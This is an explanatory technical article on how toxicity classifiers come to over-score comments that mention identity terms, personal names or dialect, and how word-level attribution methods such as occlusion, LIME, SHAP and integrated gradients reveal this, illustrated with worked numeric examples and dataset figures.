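# Detecting bias in toxicity classifiers with word-level explanations: identity terms and politician names

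## How toxicity classifiers learn to react to group words and names

A toxicity classifier is a model that scores how likely readers are to find a text rude, hateful or abusive. News sites and forums use the scores to sort, hold back or delete comments, and AI developers use them to clean the text on which they train language models. Harmless sentences often score too high because they mention a group of people. In *Conversation—AI*, a 2019 set of slides from Jigsaw, a unit of Google's parent company Alphabet, Vasserman reported examples from a Jigsaw classifier trained without any correction for bias. On a scale from 0 to 1, it gave "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today." a score of 0.82. "Being transgender is independent of sexual orientation." got 0.52, and "A Muslim is someone who follows or practices Islam." got 0.46.

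None of these sentences is hostile, but each contains an identity term, a word that names a social group without insulting it, such as "Muslim", "gay" or "woman" (this excludes slurs). Identity terms can raise a sentence's toxicity score, and so can people's names. To find out which words are responsible, practitioners compute word-level explanations, which give each word a number for how much it contributed to the classifier's score. Interpreting these numbers well requires some knowledge of how the classifier learned to react to the words.

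### From human ratings to a score

A comment is usually defined as toxic if it is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to drive someone out of a discussion, the definition in Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*. This definition doesn't provide a formula, so developers ask people to judge many comments and train a model to imitate their judgments.

The best-known collection of such judgments is the Civil Comments dataset. Civil Comments, a commenting platform for independent English-language news sites, closed in 2017 and released its archive of about 1.8 million comments for research. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) describes how crowd workers rated each comment "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" or "Not Toxic". Each comment usually had ten raters, though some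 had more than a hundred, according to *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023). The label is the share of raters who chose one of the two toxic options, so a comment that seven out of ten rated toxic is labeled 0.7. Most users of the data set the cutoff for toxicity at 0.5, which makes 8% of the comments toxic.

For about 450,000 of the comments, raters also recorded details such as the genders, religions or ethnicities each comment referred to. These labels make the dataset useful for studying bias because researchers can use them to identify comments about groups without relying on a list of words.

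A toxicity classifier has many adjustable weights. During training, a procedure runs comments through the model, compares its scores with human labels, and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. No one specifies what makes a comment toxic, so the model can come to rely on any feature of the text that helps predict the label.

The resulting score is harder to interpret than it looks. A GitHub user quotes documentation for Perspective API, the free scoring service that Jigsaw launched in 2017, as saying that a score of 0.8 for "You are an idiot" indicates that 8 out of 10 people would find the comment toxic. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reject that reading in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* because Jigsaw normalised the scores against a collection that was half toxic and half harmless, a mix found in no real comment section. If 0.8 were an accurate probability under that even split,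 Bayes' rule would reduce it to about 26% on a site where 8% of comments are toxic.

A score has no effect until someone picks a threshold, the score at or above which a text is treated as toxic. The comment software documented in the Coral Project's *talk plugin toxic comments* rejects comments that score above 0.8 by default. The GitHub discussion mentions 0.7 as a figure for social scientists, and many researchers use 0.5. The film festival example would be treated as toxic at all three thresholds, and the sentence about being transgender only at 0.5. The definition of a Muslim stays below all three, although its score is still far too high.

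A false positive is a harmless text that the classifier marks as toxic, and a false negative is a toxic text that it misses. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives. A classifier that relies on single words makes both kinds of error, because it can flag harmless texts that contain those words and miss toxic texts that avoid them. *Toxic Bias* (2023) describes an experiment in which well-known antisemitic code words substantially lowered Perspective's scores.

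### How a group word acquires its weight

Commenters attack some groups far more often than others, so the names of those groups appear more often in attacks. Data collection can make this imbalance worse. Toxic posts are rare; *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (Garg, Masud and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate of no more than about 3% of tweets. To collect enough of them, dataset builders often search by keyword or inflammatory topic, which leaves out harmless uses of the same words.

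Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, measured the imbalance in an earlier Jigsaw training set of 127,820 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. A classifier trained on it gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score. The table shows how often some of their terms occurred, and the last column gives the first figure divided by the second.

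| Term | Share of toxic comments containing it | Share of all comments containing it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.50% | 6.0 |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 5.0 |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 4.0 |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 2.0 |
| white | 0.90% | 0.70% | 1.3 |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 1.2 |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.10% | 0.9 |
| bisexual | 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.3 |

"Bisexual" was less common in toxic comments than in other comments, so a model trained on these data has no statistical reason to penalise it, while "gay" looks like strong evidence of toxicity. In a test sample from the same collection, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training comments had the same rate, roughly 58% of those containing "gay" were toxic. This agrees with Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, which reports an audit of the training set in which most comments with identity terms for race, religion and gender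 were labelled toxic.

Civil Comments holds the ordinary traffic of news sites, not the catch of a keyword search, and the imbalance is there as well. Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti (2019), in *Reading Between the Demographic Lines*, counted 405,130 comments with identity labels:

| | Toxic | Not toxic | Share toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions an identity | 33,833 | 192,401 | 15.0% |
| Mentions none | 12,202 | 166,694 | 6.8% |

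These four numbers are enough to calculate what a very simple classifier would learn. The odds that a comment is toxic are the number of toxic comments divided by the number of harmless ones. For comments that mention an identity, the odds are 33,833 / 192,401, or 0.176. For the others, they are 12,202 / 166,694, or 0.073. The ratio of the first odds to the second, called the odds ratio, is 2.4, and its natural logarithm is 0.88.

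Now take a model that gives every word a fixed weight and adds the weights up. For a comment with score *p*,

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b* + *w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ

where *b* is a constant and each *w* belongs to one word. The left-hand side is the log-odds of the score. Suppose the other words of a slightly grumpy but acceptable comment bring it to 0.35. Its log-odds are log(0.35 / 0.65) = −0.62. Add a group word with a weight of 0.88 and the sum is 0.26, which converts back to a score of 0.56. At a threshold of 0.5 the comment has gone from acceptable to toxic, and the only change is that it mentions a group.

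The same weight raises a comment that starts at 0.05 only to about 0.11, but it pushes comments just below the threshold over it. With a threshold of 0.5, this affects every comment whose other words give it a score between 0.29 and 0.5. With a threshold of 0.8, the range is 0.62 to 0.8. Criticism, bad news and accounts of discrimination are likely to fall in these ranges because they contain negative words without being abusive.

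In this kind of model, the word-level explanation does not have to be computed. The group word's attribution, or share of the score, is 0.88 in every comment that contains it.

The figure is a rough illustration. It would be the actual weight only if group words occurred independently of all other words. Abusive comments about a group also contain insults, and in a model that weighs all the words together, part of the difference will go into the weights of the insults. The category is also broad, because Reichert and colleagues counted a comment as mentioning an identity if a single rater thought so, and they pooled men and Christians with groups that attract much more abuse. They describe the comments as a random selection, but Borkan and colleagues, who built the dataset, say they used a model to pick some of them so that raters would see enough identity content. The effect is larger for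 one heavily attacked group. Borkan and colleagues found that 28.4% of comments mentioning homosexuality were toxic, against 8.0% of all comments. The same calculation gives a weight of about 1.5, enough to raise the comment's score from 0.35 to 0.71.

Such a link is a spurious association, meaning that it holds in the training data but is not a reason for the label. The raters did not label comments toxic for mentioning a group, and 85% of the comments that mentioned one were harmless. The weight on group words still reduces the model's average error because comments that mention a group have higher odds of being toxic. Training that minimizes only average error will therefore keep the weight, even though it raises the toxicity scores of the 192,401 harmless comments that mention a group.

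Modern classifiers are neural networks, which combine words instead of adding up a fixed weight for each. They can therefore treat "gay" differently after "I hate all" than after "I am a". This ability helps less than one might expect. Dixon and colleagues used such networks, and they attribute the failure to training data that did too little to make the networks use context. If nearly all the examples of a word are toxic, a model that ignores context makes few mistakes in training, so training does little to teach it the distinction.

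Borkan and colleagues found that a toxicity model can respond to both a group word and its context. They tested the first version of Perspective's toxicity model on short artificial sentences, half of them toxic, each mentioning one of fifty groups. Among the sentences with "homosexual", the model ranked a toxic one above a harmless one 98% of the time, so its scores also depended on the rest of the sentence. But the word raised the scores of harmless and toxic sentences alike, so when a harmless sentence with "homosexual" was compared with a toxic sentence about some other group, the model ranked the toxic one higher only 43% of the time, which is worse than chance.

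### Group words, personal names and dialects

Identity terms are the easiest triggers to demonstrate. In 2017, Perspective gave "I am a gay black woman" a toxicity score of 87% and rated "I am a man" among the least toxic phrases, according to an Engadget article archived in the AI Incident Database.

Unlike group words, people's names can affect toxicity scores in more than one way. A politician's name may occur in so many angry comments that it becomes a predictor of anger, just as "gay" did. A private person's name may raise the score because it is rare. ConceptNet's *You weren’t supposed to actually implement it, Google* reports higher toxicity scores for names such as "DeShawn", along with the Perspective team's explanation that the name was not in the model's vocabulary and the score was a by-product of how the model handled unknown words. The names typical of white Americans were all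 in the vocabulary. On that account, the model had learned nothing about people called DeShawn, but swapping one name for another in the same sentence still shows the higher scores.

Classifiers also react to dialect. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) summarises findings by Maarten Sap and colleagues that models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. Thomas Davidson and colleagues found the same tendency in classifiers trained on five Twitter datasets. Part of the cause is that annotators' own attitudes influence the labels they assign.

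Anyone can list identity terms and names, search for them, and replace or delete each one to see how the score changes. A dialect cannot be tested this way because it consists of spelling, grammar and word choice spread over the whole text. A classifier could therefore pass every test on a word list and still penalise people who write in that dialect. A word list can also miss talk about groups, including phrases such as "same-sex marriage", which the Civil Comments raters marked, and statements that disclose an identity without naming a group.

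### Where the classifiers are in use

Platforms have used machine-learning classifiers to moderate content since about 2016, as Bernard recounts in *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025). Smaller sites can install them as add-ons. For example, the forum software Discourse has a module that scores every new post and can automatically flag those that score above a threshold.

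The harm a biased score does depends on how the site uses it. Dixon and colleagues note that if a site deletes every comment scoring above a threshold, discussing gay life there becomes difficult. If moderators instead check every comment, starting with the highest scores, harmless comments containing "gay" may even appear sooner than others.

Less visibly, developers of language models use toxicity classifiers to filter training data, dropping text that scores too high. OpenDCAI's ready-made *PerspectiveFilter* (2025) keeps only text with a score of 0.5 or lower by default, so it would drop the comment whose score a group word raised from 0.35 to 0.56. Google, DeepMind and Cohere have reported filtering with Perspective or a similar tool, according to Hartmann and colleagues, who argue that the resulting models understand the affected communities less well. Researchers also use classifiers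 to score language models' output.

Online platforms increasingly use language models as moderators. Meta announced in January 2025 that it would use them for a second opinion on some content, and that August TikTok said it would lay off moderators and use AI systems instead. Some developers prompt a general-purpose model with instructions. Others use a guard model such as Llama Guard or ShieldGemma, which is built only to classify text as acceptable or not and takes the definition of harm as part of its input.

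These models were trained on far more text than the classifiers of 2017, but the old error persists. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for moderation by language models, includes a sentence from someone who found coming out to their parents hard and freeing. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B flagged it, and Gemma-2-9B did not. The sentence contains no identity term, so a word list would not have caught the problem. All three models are small by current standards, and one sentence is little evidence of how often this happens. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) examines a larger model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, on Civil Comments and two other datasets. It counts false positives separately for harmless comments with and without offensive words, which is the right way to distinguish a reaction to crude language from a reaction to the topic.

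Switching to a smaller, cheaper model may bring some of the bias back. A paper listed on Jigsaw's *Research* page shows that small models trained to copy a large language model often acquire hidden identity-based bias. The digital-rights organisation EFF wrote in July 2026 that such failures are a predictable result of automating judgments about language and identity at scale, though it acknowledged that automation has real benefits, chiefly in relieving human moderators.

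### The end of Perspective API

Much of what researchers know about this subject comes from one product, Perspective, which grew out of a collaboration between Jigsaw and Wikimedia. It was free, covered 18 languages and handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. The New York Times and Vox Media built it into their comment systems. It will stop working after 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the shutdown to advances in AI and falling demand for a separate tool, and offers no help with moving to another service.

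Hartmann and colleagues surveyed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Of these, 83 compared other systems with it, 61 used it to evaluate language models' output, 50 used it to measure online discussion, 29 used it to filter training data, and 18 were critiques. The researchers list several drawbacks of this dependence on Perspective.

Researchers drew conclusions that the tool could not support, for instance by using a toxicity score to measure political incivility. On tweets by members of the US Congress, the scores agreed poorly with human coding of incivility, with an F1 score of at most 0.33 out of 1 at any threshold. Results also changed without warning because Jigsaw retrained the model and published no version numbers. When another team rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a standard test set, about 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 moved the other way. The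 number of toxic prompts fell by 49%, and a published ranking of 37 language models changed order.

The most serious problem for the study of bias was that outsiders could measure a disparity but not trace its cause. Without the training data and annotation details, they could not establish whether Perspective penalised a dialect because of who rated the comments, what instructions the raters had, or which comments they saw. Perspective was also used both to label training sets and to evaluate the models trained on them, so a model that had inherited its errors scored well.

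The paper argues a position, and its evidence for the damage comes from individual studies, not from the count of 241. It also concedes that Perspective's faults are so well documented partly because Jigsaw published more than its competitors. Its point about repeatability is hard to dispute, however, because nobody will be able to rerun an experiment on Perspective after December. Only an archive will remain, in which Hartmann and colleagues have stored Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets.

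For new work, they recommend classifiers with public weights and fixed versions, though they find none that also comes with a proper account of what it measures. Detoxify, the most widely used open model, was trained on the datasets from Jigsaw's three public competitions, including Civil Comments.

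## Computing which words drove a toxicity score

In a model that adds up fixed word weights, the weights show how much each word contributed to a score. For a neural network, practitioners have to compute these contributions, called attributions, after the model has scored the text. They can either change the text and score it again or trace the calculation back through the network. Different methods often give different attributions for the same comment.

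A small example shows why. All its numbers are invented. A comment contains a name, N, and the word "wrong", W. The score depends on which of them is present:

| Words present | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 |
| N only | 0.20 |
| W only | 0.15 |
| Both | 0.60 |

The two words together raise the score by 0.55. Alone, N raises it by 0.15 and W by 0.10. The remaining 0.30 is the interaction between the words, which appears only when both are present (0.60 − 0.20 − 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.30). The methods differ mainly in how they divide this interaction between the words.

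### Reading the weights of a linear model

Liu and Avci (2019) note in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification* that a word's attribution in a linear model is its coefficient times its feature value. If the features are word counts, an identity term with a coefficient of 0.88 that occurs twice has an attribution of 1.76.

Even for a linear model, the attribution depends on the baseline each word is compared with. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, use the word's average in the data, so the attribution becomes *w*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − average of *x*ᵢ). This makes little difference for a group word that occurs in 1% of comments, where a weight of 0.88 gives an attribution of 0.87, but a word that occurs in 60% of comments keeps only 40% of its weight.

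### Occlusion

For a network, the simplest method is occlusion: score the comment, delete one word, score it again and take the difference.

*a*ᵢ = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without word *i*)

Here *f* is the toxicity score and *x* is the comment. A 40-word comment must be scored 41 times, once in full and once with each word deleted. In the example, deleting N lowers the score from 0.60 to 0.15, so N gets 0.45. Deleting W lowers it to 0.20, so W gets 0.40. These add up to 0.85, although the two words together raised the score by only 0.55. The excess of 0.30 is the interaction between the words, which occlusion counts twice because deleting either word removes it.

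Words that duplicate each other cause the opposite problem. Suppose N alone, W alone and both together all scored 0.60. Deleting either word would leave the score unchanged, so both would get zero. If a comment mentions both "gay" and "lesbian", deleting one word at a time can miss a strong effect of group words on the score, so it is worth deleting all the group words together as well.

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, found a model's mistakes by erasing a word and recording the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. Some words had negative importance, meaning that the model did better without them. In a sentiment model for film reviews, "bonehead" had this effect in "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer". An identity term that raises the toxicity score of a harmless comment also has negative importance.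 Computing importance this way requires only the model's output and human labels.

### LIME

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, deletes many words at a time. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it for any classifier that returns a probability or a yes/no label. The program makes a large number of thinned copies of the comment, each missing a random selection of words, and scores them all. It weights each copy by its closeness to the original, π = exp(−*D*²/σ²), where *D* is the distance between the two texts and σ controls how fast the weight falls. It then fits a linear model *g* that predicts the score from the words present, by minimising

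Σ π(*z*) · (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))²

over the copies *z*. The coefficients of *g* are the attributions. Ribeiro and colleagues also limit the explanation to a set number of words, so that people can read it. According to *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), the text version removes every occurrence of a chosen word at once, and its default fit is a ridge regression, a method that pulls coefficients towards zero.

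The example has only four possible copies. If all four count equally and the fit doesn't shrink the coefficients, the best fit gives 0.30 for N and 0.25 for W, with a constant of −0.025. The fitted model then predicts 0.525 for the full comment, not 0.60, because no straight-line model can pass through all four scores. If copies closer to the full comment count more, with invented weights of 1 for the full comment, 0.5 for a copy missing one word and 0.1 for the copy missing both, the attributions rise to 0.39 and 0.34. If the copy missing both words had a weight of 0, they would be 0.45 and 0.40, the same as for occlusion. LIME's attributions therefore depend on how the copies are weighted, a setting that few users look at.

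The method can still quickly show that a classifier relies on irrelevant words. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. For one post, the influential words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either belief. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. This is a spurious association like the one between "gay" and toxicity, and it could not be detected from the accuracy figure alone.

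### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they are used to divide a joint payoff among players. For a comment, the procedure starts with all the words absent, adds them one at a time, and credits each word with the resulting change in the toxicity score. That change depends on the order in which the words are added, so a word's Shapley value is its average change over every possible order.

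In the example, the two words can be added in two orders. If N is added first, it raises the score from 0.05 to 0.20 and gets 0.15. If it is added second, it raises the score from 0.15 to 0.60 and gets 0.45, so its average is 0.30. W gets 0.10 or 0.40, which averages 0.25. The two averages sum to 0.55, the total change in the score, because each word gets its effect alone plus half of the 0.30 interaction (0.15 + 0.15 for N and 0.10 + 0.15 for W). In the variant where each word alone already scored 0.60, both would get 0.275, whereas occlusion gives them zero.

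For a comment with a set *F* of words, the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (|*F*| − |*S*| − 1)! / |*F*|! ] · [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

where the sum runs over every subset *S* that leaves out word *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the score when only the words in *S* are present. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the words in *S* arrive before *i*.

Lundberg and Lee, who named their version SHAP, proved that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties: the attributions sum to the score minus its starting value, absent features get zero, and a word's attribution never falls when a change to the model makes the word contribute more. This is a strong argument for using Shapley values to divide up a score. But someone who wants to know how far the score would drop if the commenter removed the name needs 0.45, and 0.30 would mislead them.

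The number of subsets doubles with every word, so a comment of 20 words has 1,048,576 of them. Practitioners therefore estimate the values from a sample. Kernel SHAP, the general-purpose estimator of Lundberg and Lee, does this with a LIME-style regression whose weights are

π(*z*) = (*M* − 1) / [ C(*M*, *k*) · *k* · (*M* − *k*) ]

for a copy that keeps *k* of the *M* words, where C(*M*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose them. The weight is infinite for the full comment and for the empty one, which forces the fit through both of those scores. In the example, this fixes the constant at 0.05 and the sum at 0.55, and the best remaining fit is 0.30 and 0.25. LIME's own weights do not in general produce Shapley values.

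### Gradients and integrated gradients

Someone who has the network itself can avoid most of the rescoring. A network first turns each word into an embedding, a list of numbers, often several hundred long. The gradient measures how fast the score changes as each of those numbers changes. Gradient times input multiplies every number in a word's embedding by its gradient and adds up the products:

*a*ᵢ = Σⱼ *x*ᵢⱼ · ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢⱼ

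One pass forwards through the network and one back gives the attributions of all the words.

The four scores in the example are not enough to calculate a gradient, which also depends on what the network does when a word is partly present. The simplest surface through the four scores is

*f*(*n*, *w*) = 0.05 + 0.15*n* + 0.10*w* + 0.30*nw*

where *n* and *w* run from 0 for absent to 1 for present. With both words present, the gradient for *n* is 0.15 + 0.30 = 0.45 and for *w* it is 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.40. On this surface, gradient times input agrees with occlusion.

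Gradients can also fail badly. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises and then levels off. The gradient is zero on the level part, so an input that caused the whole rise gets an attribution of zero. Toxicity scores level off near 1. When a network converts log-odds to a score *p* with the logistic function, the function's slope is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at a score of 0.5 and about 0.01 at 0.99. The comments that a classifier flags most confidently may therefore have the smallest attributions.

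A variant takes the L2 norm of the gradient, √(Σⱼ (∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢⱼ)²), which is the length of the gradient vector for one word. It measures how sensitive the score is to a change in that word's embedding in any direction. The norm is never negative, so it doesn't show whether the word raised or lowered the score, and the norms of all the words don't sum to the score. However, it keeps positive and negative values from cancelling out. If an embedding had two numbers with attributions of +0.30 and −0.30, their mean would be 0 but their L2 norm would be 0.42. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 variants of explanation methods on toxicity data, summarising embedding-level attributions by both their mean and their L2 norm. In its tests, occlusion and the L2 variants were generally the best at picking out biased predictions.

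Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients as a remedy for flat regions. The method starts from a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of any signal, and moves in a straight line to the real input, averaging the gradient along the way:

IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ dα

Here *x*′ is the baseline and α is the fraction of the distance covered. The attributions add up to the input's score minus the baseline's, a property called completeness. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues use a baseline in which all the embeddings are zero. No real text corresponds to it, but they argue it works because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. Liu and Avci add up the attributions for all the dimensions of a word's embedding to get one number per word.

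On the example surface, the gradient for *n* at the point α is 0.15 + 0.30α, which averages 0.30. The average for *w* is 0.25. These averages match the Shapley values only because of the surface we chose. If the last term were 0.30*n*²*w*, the four scores would stay the same, but integrated gradients would give 0.35 for *n* and 0.20 for *w*. The split depends on how the network scores intermediate embeddings that it never receives in use. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a similar disagreement with Shapley values and say that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

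A program approximates the integral with a sum over small steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend checking that the attributions add up to the change in score and using more steps if they don't. For the first example surface, taking the gradient at the end of each of 10 steps gives a sum of 0.58 instead of 0.55. With 50 steps, the sum is 0.556.

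Liu and Avci applied integrated gradients, with 50 steps, to a network trained on Wikipedia comments. The network gave "I am gay" a toxicity score of 0.915 and "I am straight" a score of 0.085, and integrated gradients attributed most of the higher score to the word "gay". Liu and Avci then built a training penalty from such attributions.

### The dispute over attention weights

Many networks, including the transformers behind today's language models, calculate attention weights, non-negative numbers that sum to 1 and control how much each position in the text feeds into the next stage. The network already computes these weights when it scores a text, so they require no extra computation, and a heat map of them looks like an explanation of the score.

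Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights show which words drove a prediction. On recurrent networks, an older design that reads a text in sequence, they compared the ranking of words by attention with the ranking by gradient. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.37 for film reviews on IMDB and around 0.1 for a set of newsgroup posts. For the film reviews, attention agreed even less with a ranking based on deleting each word, at about 0.3. They also looked for different attention weights that would not change the prediction. In one negative review, the network's attention was mainly on "waste". Jain and Wallace constructed weights that fell on "was" instead, and the prediction remained 0.01.

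Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that whether attention weights explain a prediction depends on what counts as an explanation, and that the constructed weights did poorly on a simple diagnostic test. Finding odd alternative weights doesn't prove that the weights a network learned are meaningless. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) reports that Serrano and Smith instead altered attention weights and found that the weights often failed to identify the representations that mattered most. It also notes that the debate mostly concerned networks with a single attention mechanism. Transformers have many, so a user must first decide how to combine them.

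Attention is a poor choice for a bias audit, regardless of who is right about recurrent networks. A high attention weight on "Muslim" doesn't show whether the word raised or lowered the toxicity score. Sundararajan and colleagues observe that information also reaches the output by routes other than attention. Anyone who can read the attention weights can usually compute gradients too.

### Necessity and sufficiency

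An attribution of 0.45 can belong to a word without which the comment would pass, or to a word that gets almost any comment flagged. For an identity term the difference is important. Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022), in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, replace the single number with two probabilities, both taken over texts similar to the comment:

- necessity = the probability that changing the word removes the toxic label, in texts that have both the word and the label
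- sufficiency = the probability that inserting the word produces the toxic label, in texts that have neither

Their example is "I hate women". In a good hate-speech classifier, "women" should have high necessity, because "I hate oranges" is not hate speech, but low sufficiency, because just mentioning women is not offensive.

To estimate the two scores, Balkır and colleagues create versions of the text by masking a random subset of its words and having a language model fill each gap with one to seven tokens. The classifier then labels each version. For the necessity of "women", they take the versions that replaced "women", with or without other words, and compute the share in which the toxic label disappeared. For its sufficiency, they take the versions that kept "women" and replaced other words, and measure how often the toxic label survived, relative to a baseline prediction. If the text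 has length *n*, a version with *k* replaced words gets a weight of 1/*k* for necessity and 1/(*n* − *k*) for sufficiency, so necessity depends most on versions with few changes and sufficiency on versions that keep little besides "women".

Balkır and colleagues trained the gap-filling model only on about 130,000 posts labelled harmless. If it had learned from all kinds of posts, it might complete "I ___ women" with something hateful. The classifier would correctly flag the result, and "women" would look sufficient for a reason unrelated to the classifier.

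They tested the scores on six versions of BERT, a widely used transformer. Two were trained on each of three datasets (Founta, Davidson and Vidgen, named after their first authors), one to find hate speech and one to find abuse in general. They computed necessity and sufficiency on openly hateful template sentences about women or Muslims. Then they counted how often each classifier flagged neutral or friendly sentences about the same group, such as "I love [group]".

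| Classifier | Sufficiency, "women" | False positives, women | Sufficiency, "Muslims" | False positives, Muslims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, hate | 0.29 | 2% | 0.81 | 78% |
| Founta, abuse | 0.34 | 2% | 0.82 | 78% |
| Davidson, hate | 0.21 | 2% | 0.74 | 78% |
| Davidson, abuse | 0.43 | 31% | 0.41 | 22% |
| Vidgen, hate | 0.71 | 36% | 0.88 | 82% |
| Vidgen, abuse | 0.64 | 42% | 0.88 | 96% |

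Classifiers with higher sufficiency for a group's name on hateful sentences tend to produce more false positives on kind ones, with a correlation of 0.95 across the twelve pairs of classifier and group. Balkır and colleagues also computed average SHAP and LIME attributions for the same words, which gave correlations of 0.76 and 0.62. These attributions sometimes fail to reflect a classifier's false positive rate. The Founta and Davidson abuse classifiers have nearly equal SHAP values for "Muslims", at 0.39 and 0.37, but one flags 78% of the harmless sentences and the other 22%. LIME gave "Muslims" a slightly negative value in the Davidson hate classifier, which also flags 78%. The test was small, with twelve pairs built from two groups and short template sentences, and SHAP did reasonably well outside that one case.

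Low necessity reveals a different error. If a classifier would flag a sentence whoever its target was, it is likely to flag abuse aimed at anything. The Founta abuse classifier had the lowest necessity for both groups, 0.54 and 0.65. It flagged 72% of insults to individuals and 37% of insults to objects, such as "I really can't stand cauliflower". The Vidgen hate classifier, with necessities of 0.96 and 0.97, flagged no insults of either kind. Whether these flags are errors depends on the classifier's purpose. A hate-speech classifier should not flag either kind, while a toxicity classifier should flag insults to individuals but not to objects. Low necessity for an identity term is therefore not a fault in itself in a toxicity classifier, and sufficiency is the more important measure.

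We can calculate necessity and sufficiency for the name (N) and the word "wrong" (W) by removing words instead of replacing them with neutral ones. At a threshold of 0.5, only the comment with both words counts as toxic. Removing either word removes the toxic label, so each has a necessity of 1. Neither word triggers the label alone, so each has a sufficiency of 0. No single attribution shows that the classifier flags the combination.

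Lowering the threshold to 0.18 makes N alone, which scores 0.20, enough for a toxic label. Its sufficiency rises to 1 and its necessity remains 1. W still has a sufficiency of 0, but its necessity drops to one third, because removing W alone (weight 1) leaves the comment toxic while removing both words (weight ½) makes it non-toxic, and ½ ÷ 1½ = ⅓. These values changed although the classifier did not, so necessity and sufficiency depend on the threshold as well as the classifier.

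### Choices that change the numbers

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude from a survey of the field that every attribution method relies on assumptions. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Some of that disagreement comes from the choice of method, and some from settings within a method.

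A word's importance score depends partly on what replaces the word. Deleting it leaves a broken sentence, and the classifier may react to the break. A mask token, the placeholder used to pretrain models such as BERT, keeps the word's place, but a classifier later trained on ordinary comments wasn't trained to handle masks. If BERT fills the gap instead, its prediction is often the original word, which makes predictable words look unimportant. Balkır and colleagues reran their experiment with masks instead of generated text. Sufficiency changed by at most 0.01, but necessity fell in every case. For "women" in the Founta abuse classifier, it fell from 0.54 to 0.19.

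The choice of baseline in integrated gradients raises the same issue. Sundararajan and colleagues advise checking that the baseline's score is near zero, whereas Liu and Avci describe the baseline as an input for which the model's prediction is uncertain. If a text scores 0.915, its word attributions add up to 0.865 with a baseline that scores 0.05, but only 0.415 with one that scores 0.5.

**Score or log-odds.** Converting the four scores of the example to log-odds gives this comparison:

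| | On scores | On log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Total change | 0.55 | 3.35 |
| Interaction | 0.30 (55% of total) | 0.58 (17% of total) |
| Occlusion, N and W | 0.45 and 0.40 | 2.14 and 1.79 |
| Shapley values, N and W | 0.30 and 0.25 | 1.85 and 1.50 |

A model that added the words' separate effects in log-odds would score the comment with both words at 0.46. This would appear as an interaction of 0.16 on the score scale, even though the model treats each word independently. Roughly half of the interaction in the example therefore comes from converting log-odds to scores. Log-odds are better for comparing a word's effect across comments, because a fixed weight has the same size in all of them, while scores are better for checking whether a word pushed a comment over the threshold.

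**Word pieces or whole words.** Many classifiers split rare words into pieces, so a surname may become three or four pieces. Adding the integrated-gradients attributions of a word's pieces preserves the total. If a name had two pieces with attributions of 0.25 and 0.05, their sum would be 0.30, their maximum 0.25 and their mean 0.15. Wang and colleagues use the attribution with the largest absolute value among a comment's group words, and report that sums and averages gave similar results. For occlusion, removing all the pieces at once is safer because any piece left behind may still identify the name. For the same reason, it is safer to remove a first name and surname together, along with any repeated mentions.

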